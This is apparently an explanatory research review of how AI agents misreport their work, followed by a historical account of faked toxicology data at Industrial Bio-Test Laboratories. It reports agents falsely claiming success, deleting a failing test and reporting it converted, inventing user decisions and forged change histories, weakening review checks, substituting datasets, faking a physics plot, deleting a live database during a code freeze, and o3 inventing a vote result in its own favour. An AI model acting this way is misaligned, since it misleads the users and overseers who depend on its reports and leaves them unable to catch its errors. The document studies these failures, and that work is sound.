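These rates count silence as well as explicit false claims, so they are more comparable to OverclaimBench's 80.4% than to its 52.8%. Some of the silence came from the instructions, because many tasks required the answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list. Removing this requirement reduced concealment by 22.5 to 40 percentage points in the three models that Guo and colleagues retested. Telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual also reduced it, but the three models still concealed the problem in 25% to 50% of tasks.

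The invented documents are the most serious result for anyone who relies on transcripts. In some runs, the agent wrote a medical record or policy report, saved it under the name the user had asked for, and then read and analysed it. The transcript contains a real tool call that opens a real file, so a check like OverclaimBench's would count the file as opened. An auditor would also have to find out where the file came from, as a laboratory auditor must when an analyst renames an old data file.

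GPT-5 was the only model that never concealed a missing document, and Guo and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's training against deception explains this. But GPT-5 hid a failed download in 72.5% of tasks and an unreadable file in 62.5%. The training also seems not to have prevented misleading reports on long tasks. In OverclaimBench, 93.6% of the incomplete reviews by the three GPT-5.6 models were misleading, even though OpenAI had introduced the training before releasing them. Teaching a model to admit that a task is impossible apparently doesn't ensure that it will admit leaving a possible task unfinished.

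### Comparing the claim with the end state

Some tasks leave results that software can check afterwards. If an agent says it has refunded a customer, for example, the refund should appear in the database. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, used such checks to study "false success", in which an agent claims to have completed a task it failed.

Most of the data came from tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service for airlines, shops and telephone companies. Agents from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs. Their reports falsely claimed success in 35.6% of the failures, were honest in 43.5% and were ambiguous in the rest. The rate of false claims ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model whose chain of thought tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked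 instead of checks on whether it had.

These agents hid failure less often than those in OverclaimBench, but the larger difference is that they completed 82% of their tasks. If every successful agent reported its success, between 89% and 93% of the claims of success were true, depending on how one counts ambiguous messages. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tested agents as patients' advocates, falls between the two. Of 717 summaries that clearly claimed completion, 68% came from runs that achieved every required outcome. Most of the incomplete runs ended because the agent chose to stop, and about a fifth reached the limit on actions.

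Advani found much more false success in AppWorld, a set of tasks involving personal apps. Agents recorded success or failure in a database when they finished, and they recorded success in 75.8% of the failed runs that had such an entry. The models were old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. The figure excludes two agent designs that recorded success at the end of every finished run, regardless of the outcome.

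Agents falsely reported success in only 3% of the telephone company tasks they failed, compared with 45% for airlines and 48% for shops. In the telephone tasks, the simulated customer could also check whether the problem was fixed. This may have discouraged or corrected false claims, but it was the only such setting, and it differed from the others in other ways too.

Checking end states has two weaknesses as a test for drylabbing. It counts an agent that cancels the wrong booking and reports a cancellation as a false success, although the agent did act and may have made a mistake. More importantly here, it can miss a review that never happened. Reading a file doesn't change a database, so the end state may be the same whether or not the agent read the file, and the difference is visible only in the transcript.

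Another AI model may be a poor substitute for these checks. Advani tested how well five models could identify false successes from the records of runs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None scored above 0.65, even with a full specification of the task, because they tended to accept confident closing messages. A simple program trained on the words in the records scored about 0.83. When each method could flag 10% of runs for human review, the program caught 72% of the false successes and the best AI judge caught 13%, although half of the program's flags were false alarms. OverclaimBench's judge had an easier task because its input already identified the files the agent had not opened, as determined by software.

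A final state can also look right even if the agent never tested it. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that the final version of its program produced the required output in both test cases. It had tested earlier versions, but the file it submitted differed from all of them.

### Searches that stop early

Claims about searches are harder to check than claims about files, because there is usually no list of everything the search should have covered. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, avoided this problem by using 215 questions whose answers had to satisfy at least three conditions. An agent that had checked its answer properly should have found evidence for every condition.

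An AI evaluator went through each run step by step. For every possible answer and every condition, it recorded whether the search results supported the condition and whether the agent's reasoning treated it as satisfied. Human reviewers agreed with 93% of its decisions about which answers lacked full support. It found four common patterns:

- In a bare assertion, the agent treats a condition as satisfied although nothing in the search results supports it.
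- In an overlooked refutation, the results contradict the answer and the agent keeps it anyway.
- In stagnation, the agent repeats searches that find nothing new and then gives up on the remaining conditions.
- In a premature exit, the agent answers without ever addressing one of the conditions.

Without extra help, agents gave answers that lacked full support in 52% to 95% of cases. The best agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, answered 56.7% of the questions correctly, but 19.1% of its answers were correct without full support, and a grader who looked only at the answers would have given it full credit for those searches.

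A model can give an unsupported answer without overclaiming, because it may already know from its training that a condition holds and may not say how it checked. Bare assertions are the closest of the four patterns to drylabbing, because the agent treats a check as done when it has no result. Tongyi DeepResearch made fewer premature exits than a simpler agent built on the gpt-oss-20b model (33% compared with 55%) but more bare assertions (20% compared with 7%). Ko and colleagues suggest that its longer searches touched on more conditions without settling them.

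They also gave agents a running list of which conditions had evidence. With the larger gpt-oss-120b model, this reduced unsupported answers from 76.3% to 49.8% and raised accuracy from 39.1% to 50.7%. Forcing the agent to search longer reduced unsupported answers almost as much, to 52.9%, but raised accuracy only to 41.3%. The list made almost no difference to Tongyi DeepResearch, whose rate of unsupported answers fell from 52.1% to 51.4%, so losing track of the conditions cannot be the whole explanation.

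Agents also stop early when there is only one thing to find. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents on sites designed to steer them towards worse products. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times on the hardest tasks. Each time, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought an acceptable product rather than the best one. Agents often said they had searched enough, but they did so in both successful and failed runs, so users could learn little from the statement.

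Some false claims about searches come from how a tool words its output. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) tested this by varying the wording. With misleading wording, agents made unsupported claims in 62% to 100% of answers, depending on the type of claim. For example, an agent might give the number of results returned as the total number in the archive. Clear wording reduced false claims about completeness from 62% to zero, which suggests that those agents were repeating what they had been shown rather than inventing a more thorough search. Clear wording did little when the tool had not returned what the user wanted. When the user asked for a scan number and the tool returned only a clearly labelled document number, agents still presented it as the scan number in 94% of answers.

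## Coding agents in everyday use: how often success is misreported

OverclaimBench and similar experiments use tasks on which researchers expected agents to cut corners, so they can't show how often developers receive false reports in ordinary work. To estimate that, Zhang and colleagues at Transluce examined about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and published the results in August 2026. More than half came from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers had agreed to contribute, and the rest came from Transluce's own programming work. A session is one whole conversation between a developer and an agent, so it can contain many requests and reports.

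### How the researchers counted overselling

The researchers looked for "overselling", which is when an agent would lead a reasonable user to believe that the work is materially better, more complete or more thoroughly verified than the transcript supports. Intent doesn't matter, but the agent must have had the accurate account available in its tool outputs, logs or reasoning. Overselling is broader than overclaiming and includes saying that a feature works when the agent had no way to test it, or leaving an error message out of a summary that reports success.

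An AI judge, Claude Opus 5, read each transcript and listed the agent's claims about the state of the work, including those in checklists and notes attached to code changes. It then looked for evidence behind each claim, as in a data audit. For example, if an agent said the tests passed but the transcript contained no command that ran them, the claim counted as overselling. A claim was excused only if the same message disclosed that particular gap, so a later correction did not excuse it.

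Claude Fable drafted the judge's instructions from a short description and some examples, and the researchers rewrote them by hand where necessary. They tried the instructions on 100 randomly chosen sessions and compared the verdicts with their own labels for a small set of transcripts. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against each verdict of severe overselling, and used the disagreements to revise the instructions again. Most of this checking was meant to prevent false alarms among the severe cases, so the rate of severe overselling is probably more reliable than the overall rate.

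A case was severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious. Flagrant conduct included reading a failed test and then reporting success, and repeating a false claim after the user had demanded accurate reports. Serious consequences included putting untested code into live use and hiding a leak of user data. Misreading a log was an honest mistake and not severe. But Zhang did not accept that excuse when nothing in the transcript could have suggested the reported result, so inventing a test result counted as flagrant even if the agent's reasoning showed no sign of intent.

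In one of the mildest cases, an agent added a missing link to a website's sidebar, put the new version online and tested several other functions. It then listed the link under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. The agent had good reason to expect the link to be there, and the user could check by looking at the page. The researchers considered this a borderline case of overselling.

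### A deleted test reported as converted

In a more serious session, an agent removing a feature from a program had to update its integration tests, which check that the program's parts work together. One test kept failing, and the agent deleted it. Zhang shows that the agent acknowledged the deletion in its reasoning but added that "most of the core functionality remains intact". It then told the user "Integration Tests Converted", with a tick. It said it had converted every reference to the old feature, and listed 16 converted tests in the file that had contained the deleted one.

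The agent must have been aware of the deletion, because it had described it immediately before writing the report. The code compiled and passed a linter, a program that looks for common errors and poor style, as the agent mentioned, but neither check detects a missing test. Running all the tests would not have revealed the deletion either, since a test suite gives results only for the tests it still contains, and deleting a failing test makes those results look better. To catch the deletion, the user would have had to compare the file with its earlier version or read the agent's reasoning.

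Because the test had run and failed, this was falsification rather than drylabbing.

### A broken tool and invented answers

Another session is closer to drylabbing. A developer had started a planning process in which the agent was supposed to ask questions and record the answers in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The tool for asking questions was broken. The agent called it 16 times, and each time the tool returned a message that the user had answered, followed by a blank.

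After every blank, the agent stated in its reasoning a specific choice that the user had supposedly made, such as keeping the existing footer on a website. It wrote a dozen of these choices into the file, saved it to the project and presented a summary headed "Decisions Captured". The developer noticed the problem in the summary and asked where the answers had come from. The agent admitted that it had made up all the decisions.

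The tool's misleading message that the user had answered may have contributed, but it could not have suggested the content of any answer. The transcript contains all 16 calls, but readers can tell that nobody answered only from the calls' outputs.

The researchers rated the case severe because the agent's conduct was flagrant. But the consequences were minor, since the file was on a separate branch of the project and the agent's changes could be undone. If the developer had only skimmed the summary, other agents might have built the product to specifications nobody had chosen.

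### How often it happened

Zhang also measured "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens a test or review process without the user's permission. The table shows the share of sessions that contained each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Public SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling, any severity | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion, any severity | 14.7% | 0.7% |
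| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |

The judge assessed overselling in 4,788 public sessions and 3,627 of Transluce's own, so the severe rates represent about 86 public sessions and about four of Transluce's. Some severe cases of monitor evasion also involved false reports, such as an agent claiming that a reviewing agent had approved its work.

The same judge, applying the same rules to both collections, found overselling six times as often in the public one. The difference presumably comes from the developers, their tasks and their models, so no single rate describes ordinary use. A few users can also strongly affect the results. One SWE-chat user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because that user had set detailed review rules that agents could break.

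Most of the public sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, which oversold in 34.5% of them. The rates for other Claude models ranged from 17.4% for Opus 4.7 to 62.2% for Haiku 4.5, but both of those models had fewer than 50 sessions. Developers also choose different models for different work, so the researchers warn against using these figures to compare models.

### Why experiments find higher rates

The 1.8% rate of severe overselling is far below OverclaimBench's 52.8% rate of overclaims, but the OverclaimBench figure is a share of incomplete reviews only. Across all OverclaimBench runs, the rate is 35.9%, almost the same as the 34.7% of public sessions with overselling of any severity. The match is partly a coincidence, because overselling includes more types of claim and a long session gives an agent more opportunities to make one.

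The stricter threshold explains part of the remaining difference, but probably not all of it, because many of OverclaimBench's false claims would also have been severe under Transluce's rules, which treat a report of steps that never occurred as flagrant. The tasks must matter too, since few developers ask an agent to read 240 files in one go, and an agent that finishes its work has no skipped steps to misreport.

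Ordinary coding requests are also easier to check, since a developer can often run the program. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which inspired Transluce's categories, Greenblatt says his own use of agents probably makes misbehaviour more common and more visible, because he often gives them work that is very difficult or hard to check and lets them run for a long time without supervision.

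Transluce's method also misses some misleading reports that OverclaimBench would count. Its judge has no list of unopened files like OverclaimBench's, so to find an omission it has to detect what is missing from the whole transcript. The researchers found this much harder than spotting a false statement, and they chose not to measure laziness for similar reasons.

The two rates are therefore useful for different decisions. OverclaimBench is more relevant to someone who wants an agent to review hundreds of documents, because its tasks resemble that work. A company estimating how many false reports its programmers will receive should start with the rates from real sessions. Even at a rate of 1.8%, a team with 100 sessions like those in SWE-chat would have an 84% chance of at least one severe case, if sessions were independent.

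### False reports that developers noticed

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a larger collection of 20,574 sessions, which included SWE-chat. They counted only problems that a developer had objected to in the conversation. An AI model extracted possible episodes, and a second pass discarded nearly half of them for inadequate evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

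Agents misreported the status of their own work in 22.58% of the episodes. Typically, an agent said a feature worked or a test had passed, and the developer's next message showed otherwise. In more than a quarter of these cases, the agent also broke an explicit instruction, for example by reporting that it had met one of the developer's conditions when it had not.

The 22.58% is a share of the episodes in which something had already gone wrong, not of all sessions. Agents misreported their work in about 3,640 episodes, which would be 18% of sessions if each had occurred in a different one. The true share is lower because some sessions contained several of these episodes.

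This 18% is an upper limit only for false reports that developers noticed and complained about. A developer will probably object when a button does nothing, but has no similarly quick way to test a claim like "I checked every file." The method is therefore likely to miss false claims about checks, the kind closest to drylabbing, more often than false claims about features. It also misses cases where developers fixed the problem themselves without complaining.

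In about half of the false reports, Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause because the logs did not show enough of the project or of what the agent had run. Agents rarely corrected themselves. Only 9.33% of all episodes had a visible resolution. Of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer complained in 91.49% and unprompted in 2.99%.

False reports made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but they may not have become more frequent, because the overall rate of problems per developer message fell. Part of the increase in share reflects the fact that command-line sessions became more common later in the period. False reports made up 26.66% of episodes in command-line tools, where developers tend to delegate larger jobs, and 20.36% in code editors, where they work more closely with the agent. Within each type of tool, the upward trend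 was not statistically significant.

### Forged evidence and the Replit incident

Users often publish the worst cases as complaints on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults. Al Hasan and Biswas started with 16,586 such reports about 13 coding models and tools, and confirmed 547 safety failures. In 86 of them, an agent claimed without evidence to have taken an action or investigated a problem. In 53, an agent forged supporting evidence, such as the output of a command. In another 50, an agent confidently presented flawed or untested work as sound.

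Forged evidence is more dangerous than a false statement because it can mislead a user who asks for proof. In one incident, a user told an agent to keep the design of a data-collection component. The agent rewrote the component anyway, and the program crashed. The agent then invented a history of code changes to explain the crash. It later wrote that it had "tried to blame the user instead of admitting I broke it". The user could have exposed the forgery by checking the project's version-control history, which is separate from the agent's messages.

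These counts are a poor measure of how often agents forge evidence. Everyone who filed a report had already experienced a problem, and people are more likely to report serious ones. The counts also depend on how the researchers classified each incident. A separate classification of what the agents did lists 60 instances of fabrication during bug fixing alone, more than the 53 in the main list.

Al Hasan and Biswas also mention an incident in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The user, the investor Jason Lemkin, described the incident publicly in July 2025 and said that the agent had also invented data and misreported test results. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, but the claims about invented data and false test reports come from Lemkin's posts.

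### Invented results in other kinds of work

Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes similar behaviour in the AI Village, a public project in which agents share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals. When users asked for the result of a vote on whether o3 should remain the group's leader, o3 made up a result in its own favour without checking. Another agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, checked the votes and found that nine of the 13 were against o3. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made a false report, saying it had successfully programmed a controller for wheeled robots when it had run no tests and had no robot.

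These models are old, and Tekofsky selected striking examples instead of measuring a rate. More recently, the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes evaluated agents on 12 routine tasks, such as processing refunds and preparing for new employees. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) report that the transcripts showed mismatches between what agents claimed and what they did. The institutes were mainly studying leaks of sensitive data, which suggests that false reports can occur even in tests that aren't designed to provoke them.

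### What developers measure

AI developers can examine far more sessions than outside researchers can, but their figures often use a different unit. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that a group of incidents that includes disabled checks occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic found that in these cases the model was trying to complete the user's task and had no goal of its own. This rate appears almost 200 times lower than the 1.9% rate of severe monitor evasion in SWE-chat.

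A completion, however, is usually a single response, and an agent may produce dozens in a session. Tang and colleagues cite an analysis of 6,000 SWE-chat sessions with more than 355,000 tool calls, or about 59 per session. If each call took one completion, a rate of 0.01% per completion could affect up to 0.6% of sessions. That would remove most of the apparent difference, even before allowing for the different definitions of misbehaviour. OpenAI's estimates of deception in ordinary use have the same limitation, because they are shares of responses rather than sessions.

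General measures of honesty can also be a poor guide to false reports of success. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models because, in some circumstances, it was more likely to follow system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model) that told it to lie. An agent that reports a test it never ran has usually not been told to lie, so a model could improve on one of these problems and get worse on the other.

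Awareness of being tested, which OpenAI and Apollo Research found in GPT-6 Astra, also complicates Anthropic's tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, which examine the model's internal activity as well as its output. In 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found evidence that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a choice it made. The result is also relevant to the more widely available Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic says is the same underlying model with different safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

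cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without one, a customer cannot tell how far to adjust the results of Anthropic's tests when predicting what the model will do in ordinary use.

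## AI research agents: invented results, and what a reviewer can see

Developers can often run the program that an agent has written, but readers of a scientific paper did not watch the experiments and often cannot repeat them. In May 2026 *Science* reported that two AI systems that carry out research and write papers about it had fabricated results and omitted unfavourable ones. The story was based on experiments in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025). Luo and colleagues also measured how many faults a reviewer could detect from a finished paper alone and from the paper together with its code and logs, which is close to comparing a paper audit with a data audit.

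### Two systems that write papers

Agent Laboratory, from the chip company AMD and Johns Hopkins University, takes a person's research idea, reviews the literature, plans and runs experiments, and writes a report. AI Scientist v2, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, also proposes the ideas itself. It tries many versions of an experiment and develops the most promising. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that three papers by AI Scientist v2 were submitted to a machine-learning workshop in 2025, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance.

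Both systems can work from start to finish without human help. Luo and colleagues ran them on models available in 2025, including OpenAI's o3-mini, so the error rates they found are weak evidence about current agents.

### A score that honest work could not reach

The researchers invented a task that could not have been in either system's training data. Each system had to develop a program that decides whether a row of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule, such as having exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The researchers gave each system 20,000 labelled rows for training the program, 5,000 for tuning it and 10,000 for a final test.

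The researchers had secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels to catch systems that used the test answers during training. Even a program that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only 80% or 70%, so a higher score meant that something had gone wrong. Neither system used the test answers this way, but in seven of the 40 runs a system replaced the data it was supposed to use.

In five of its 20 runs, AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up a new dataset, although its instructions included a script for loading the real one. It reported 97% to 100% accuracy in four of these runs, and some of the papers did not disclose the change. Agent Laboratory used part of the data in one run and reported 71%, just above the 70% limit. In another, it generated artificial data, giving faster training or prototyping as the reason in its logs. Neither paper mentioned the substitution.

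The paper based on artificial data reported 66% accuracy, which was below the limit and looked unremarkable. A test with a known answer can therefore miss invented work if the result is plausible.

In these runs the system did not use the data named in the paper, much as the Arizona laboratory substituted purified water for a missing sample. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, which summarises the *Science* story, says the agents fabricated results when experiments didn't go as expected. Luo and colleagues offer a less dramatic explanation, that the systems' internal scoring seems to favour quick solutions that produce high scores.

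### Choosing results by their test scores

Machine-learning researchers are supposed to set the test data aside until the end. If they test many versions of a program and publish the one with the best test score, that score will probably exaggerate how well the program works on new data. Both systems use an automatic scorer to choose among versions, and Luo and colleagues found that the scorer had access to the test results.

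To find out whether this mattered, they took 20 projects with five versions of an experiment each, ranked from best to worst. They swapped the test scores so that the version with the worst training and tuning results had the best test score. Each system made 200 choices before the swap and 200 after. AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst version before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%.

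This shows that the systems favour good test scores, but it does not show how often their published papers conceal worse ones. Other results looked more like carelessness. When Agent Laboratory had to choose four of 20 datasets for its tests, it usually took the first four on the list. AI Scientist v2, however, seemed to favour easy datasets, which made up 47.1% of its choices when it could see the best previous scores and 18.0% when it could not.

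### What a reviewer caught with and without the logs

For the detection experiment, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects for each of four faults. Half the projects in each set had the fault. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was given a description of the fault to look for and reviewed every project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

| Fault | Caught from paper alone | False alarms from paper alone | Caught with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
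|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of datasets | 67 of 100 | 52 of 100 | 87 of 100 | 42 of 100 |
| Test data used in training | 47 of 100 | 56 of 100 | 83 of 100 | 22 of 100 |
| Misleading choice of measure | 42 of 100 | 44 of 100 | 76 of 100 | 29 of 100 |
| Version chosen for its test score | 32 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 67 of 100 | 27 of 100 |
| All four | 188 of 400 | 177 of 400 | 313 of 400 | 120 of 400 |

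The reviewer flagged 47% of the faulty projects and 44% of the sound ones when it saw only the paper, so its verdict barely distinguished between them. Similarly, an audit of paperwork in Massachusetts failed to expose the drug analyst Annie Dookhan. When the reviewer had the logs and code, it flagged 78% of the faulty projects, and its overall accuracy rose from 51% to 74%.

That still leaves 87 missed faults and 120 false alarms. The false alarms would be a bigger problem for a journal than in the experiment, because most submissions would presumably not have any given fault. If 100 of 1,000 papers had it, a reviewer with these error rates would catch 78 of them and wrongly flag 270 of the other 900, so only 22% of its flags would be correct.

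When a fault was rare or absent in the systems' real output, the researchers inserted it by hand and edited the logs to match. They did not test whether the reviewer could detect invented datasets, the fault closest to drylabbing. The reviewer always received the logs and code together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

### Newer agents and newer auditors

*DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a paper on a research agent of the same name, ran a similar test with a stronger auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used 50 claims from the final reports of each of three research agents, with 25 altered to exaggerate the results. A score of 1 meant that the auditor found every altered claim and raised no false alarms. The auditor scored between 0.14 and 0.32 with only the reports, and 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's own records.

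The auditor did worse with the other two agents' records, which were not as well organised. One report gave a dataset's coverage as 58.7% when the true figure was 44.3%. Only three of six audits detected this, because the true figure was in a separate file that the summary file only pointed to. All three audits of another report missed the removal of a warning about using the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. The evidence was in the records, but scattered across several experiments. The developers were testing their own product, but these examples make it plausible that how records are organised matters, as well as whether they exist.

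They also gave eight people an hour each to find planted errors in a paper. The four who had only the paper and its code found an average of 0.25 errors each, while the four who also had the research records and an AI audit agent to question found an average of 3.50. The code was evidently little help to people who didn't have time to work through it.

Papers by other recent agents also look better than the work behind them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three coding agents write 39 papers each. An AI reviewer that saw only the papers gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, compared with 5.34 for rejected human papers and 5.59 for accepted ones. When the researchers checked each paper against its code and logs, they found mismatches in the reported results or methods in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77%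 of Kimi Code's. Some of Kimi Code's papers reported results for rival methods that it had never run, which is drylabbing in the strict sense.

*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) cites another study in which experts examined ten AI-written papers that had passed an automated review. The experts flagged fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews.

Research agents don't always invent results. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 six days each to answer two open research questions. Human experts graded the resulting papers and rejected both, but the researchers read the logs and code and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had begun with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. It had been told to double-check their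 work, which may explain why it did better than the agents in OverclaimBench that relied on subagents.

### A physicist and a plot that was too good

In December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a real calculation with no planted errors. Schwartz writes in *Vibe physics*, published by Anthropic, that the aim was to predict the shape of the spray of particles that forms when electrons and positrons collide, at a point where the usual approximations break down. He chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself and guided Claude only by written instructions.

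Within three days Claude had produced a professional-looking 20-page draft. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make its plots match instead of looking for the errors behind the mismatch. He had it make corrections until it reported no more mistakes. A later plot showed the prediction with an uncertainty band, and it looked excellent. Schwartz had asked for the band to combine three sources of uncertainty, but Claude had decided that one was too large and left it out, then altered the curve to make it smoother.

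That was falsification, but other parts were closer to drylabbing. When Schwartz asked Claude to verify its formulas, it wrote "verification" documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper. He says Claude often reported verifying things it had not checked.

Schwartz concluded that he would have to check every step himself. He found that the formula the whole paper depended on was wrong because Claude had taken it from a different physical system without adapting it. Confirming this took him hours, but Claude corrected the formula after a brief instruction. He then told Claude which standard cross-checks to run, and each exposed more bugs. He also had Claude write out its calculations in full and asked GPT and Gemini to check them. This helped, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms, and Schwartz had to find them.

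Getting the results right took about a week. The corrected plot looks similar to the faked one, so a journal's reviewer could not have told from the figure alone which was real. Someone who knew what uncertainty the plot should include would have seen from the plotting code that it was missing. The wrong formula was harder to catch, because a reviewer could trace its source in the logs but would have to understand the physics to recognise that it did not apply.

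Schwartz writes that Claude hoped he would not notice the faked results, but his account does not establish this. He also says that, under pressure, Claude tended to give whatever answer he seemed to want, which would explain the faking without a plan to deceive. He still estimates that Claude made his research ten times faster. He published the paper in January 2026 and took full responsibility for its content.

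### Should journals require the logs?

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require and audit the complete logs and code for any paper produced by an AI system. Shah also proposed this in Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026). According to NDTV, Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, called the findings "worth taking seriously" but noted that such systems already carry disclaimers about the need for human oversight. Logs would let someone else check the work, whereas a disclaimer leaves the checking to authors, who may be under pressure to publish.

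One difficulty is the amount of material a reviewer would have to read. Schwartz's project went through 110 drafts and 36 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Reviewers are already overstretched, and Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, does not ask them to verify every line of a paper, let alone its logs. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) argues that detailed records are useful only if they reduce reviewers' work, and suggests measuring how long reviewers take to find unsupported claims with and without such records.

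AI auditors could do most of the reading, but people would have to check their false alarms. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) adapted Luo and colleagues' auditor and ran it on 96 agent-written research reports and their code. They also checked the reports by hand and found problems in 28, such as a method that differed from its description. The auditor flagged 94 of the 96 reports, including all 28 with problems. A system that Shen and colleagues designed for the task caught 23 of the 28 and raised 16 false alarms.

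Their system also reran experiments, much as a laboratory might retest a sample. It could reproduce the reported figures for 33 of the 96 reports, but eight of those 33 had problems in the code, so rerunning was not enough by itself. Shen and colleagues started with 188 reports but had to set aside 92, mostly because datasets or trained models were unavailable, a problem that a rule covering only logs and code would not solve.

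Confidentiality can also keep reviewers from seeing the logs. Kirgis and colleagues withheld the detailed logs for one of their two projects because publishing them would have disclosed another team's unpublished research. In one run, an agent also saved an access token, which works like a password, among its project files. *Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) proposes replacing prompts and responses with hashes, short codes computed from a text that change if anyone edits it. An auditor who later obtains the text can confirm that it is the original. But nobody can detect an invented dataset from hashes alone, so a journal would still need a trusted person to examine the full logs.

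Authors could also edit their logs before submitting them, as Luo and colleagues did when they inserted faults. Hashes would help only if someone recorded them before the author could change the logs.

Even a well-designed rule would depend on authors admitting that AI had done the work. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for research done mainly by AI, required authors to describe the roles of people and AI at every stage, according to Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science*. Its authors had no reason to hide their use of AI, but authors elsewhere may. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) cites a study of 5,114 journals, about 70% of which had a policy on AI. Signs of AI writing followed similar trends in journals with and without a policy.

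## Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories: invented safety data and the duty to keep raw data

In 1976, American drug regulators discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), the country's largest private testing laboratory, had reported results it could not support. They responded with rules that require laboratories to keep the raw data from animal safety tests and show them to inspectors. Journals are still debating a similar rule, which would require the logs behind papers written by AI.

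Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, tested drugs, pesticides, food additives and soap ingredients on animals. Manufacturers sent its reports to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) as evidence that their products were safe. *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2023) reports that IBT carried out about 22,000 toxicology studies, between 35% and 40% of all tests done in private American laboratories.

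### Invented weights, blood tests and survivors

In a long-term toxicology study, staff feed a chemical to groups of rats or mice for up to two years. They weigh the animals regularly, test their blood and urine, and examine the organs of those that die. One study can contain thousands of measurements, and IBT mixed invented measurements with real ones.

Philip Smith, an assistant toxicologist, worked on IBT's studies of PCBs, industrial chemicals made by Monsanto. He later testified that nobody had collected the animals' weights for some periods. He said he plotted the weights he could find, and his superior, Paul Wright, made up numbers "out of his head" to fill the gaps. Rosner and Markowitz, who quote this testimony, have been expert witnesses against Monsanto, but Smith was describing under oath what he had watched Wright do.

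IBT also reported blood tests it apparently never ran. The drug company Syntex had hired it to feed naproxen, an arthritis drug, to rats. Schneider's magazine article *Faking It*, which draws on grand jury testimony, describes how Smith tried to write the final report in 1971 and could not find the last blood and urine results. The file contained a note that the work had been postponed. Smith and the manager of the pathology laboratory searched the freezer for samples and checked the schedules and staff time records, then concluded that nobody had done the tests. Smith left the tables blank and said he would not sign the report. The finished version had numbers in the tables and his name on the signature page.

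Donovan Gordon, an IBT pathologist, saw damage in the rats' stomachs that he attributed to anaemia caused by the drug. He asked for the blood data to support this, but nobody could find them, so he relied on the figures in the report, which had been invented. Because they looked normal, he changed his conclusion.

Wright gave Smith a table showing almost no early deaths in two mouse studies for the pesticide maker Chemagro. But the technician who looked after the mice told Smith that so many had died that Wright had ordered 1,000 replacements, with instructions not to record them. Even if the measurements of the replacement mice were genuine, a report that omits when each animal joined the study can make a dangerous chemical look safe, because a cancer may take many months to appear.

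### How the FDA found out

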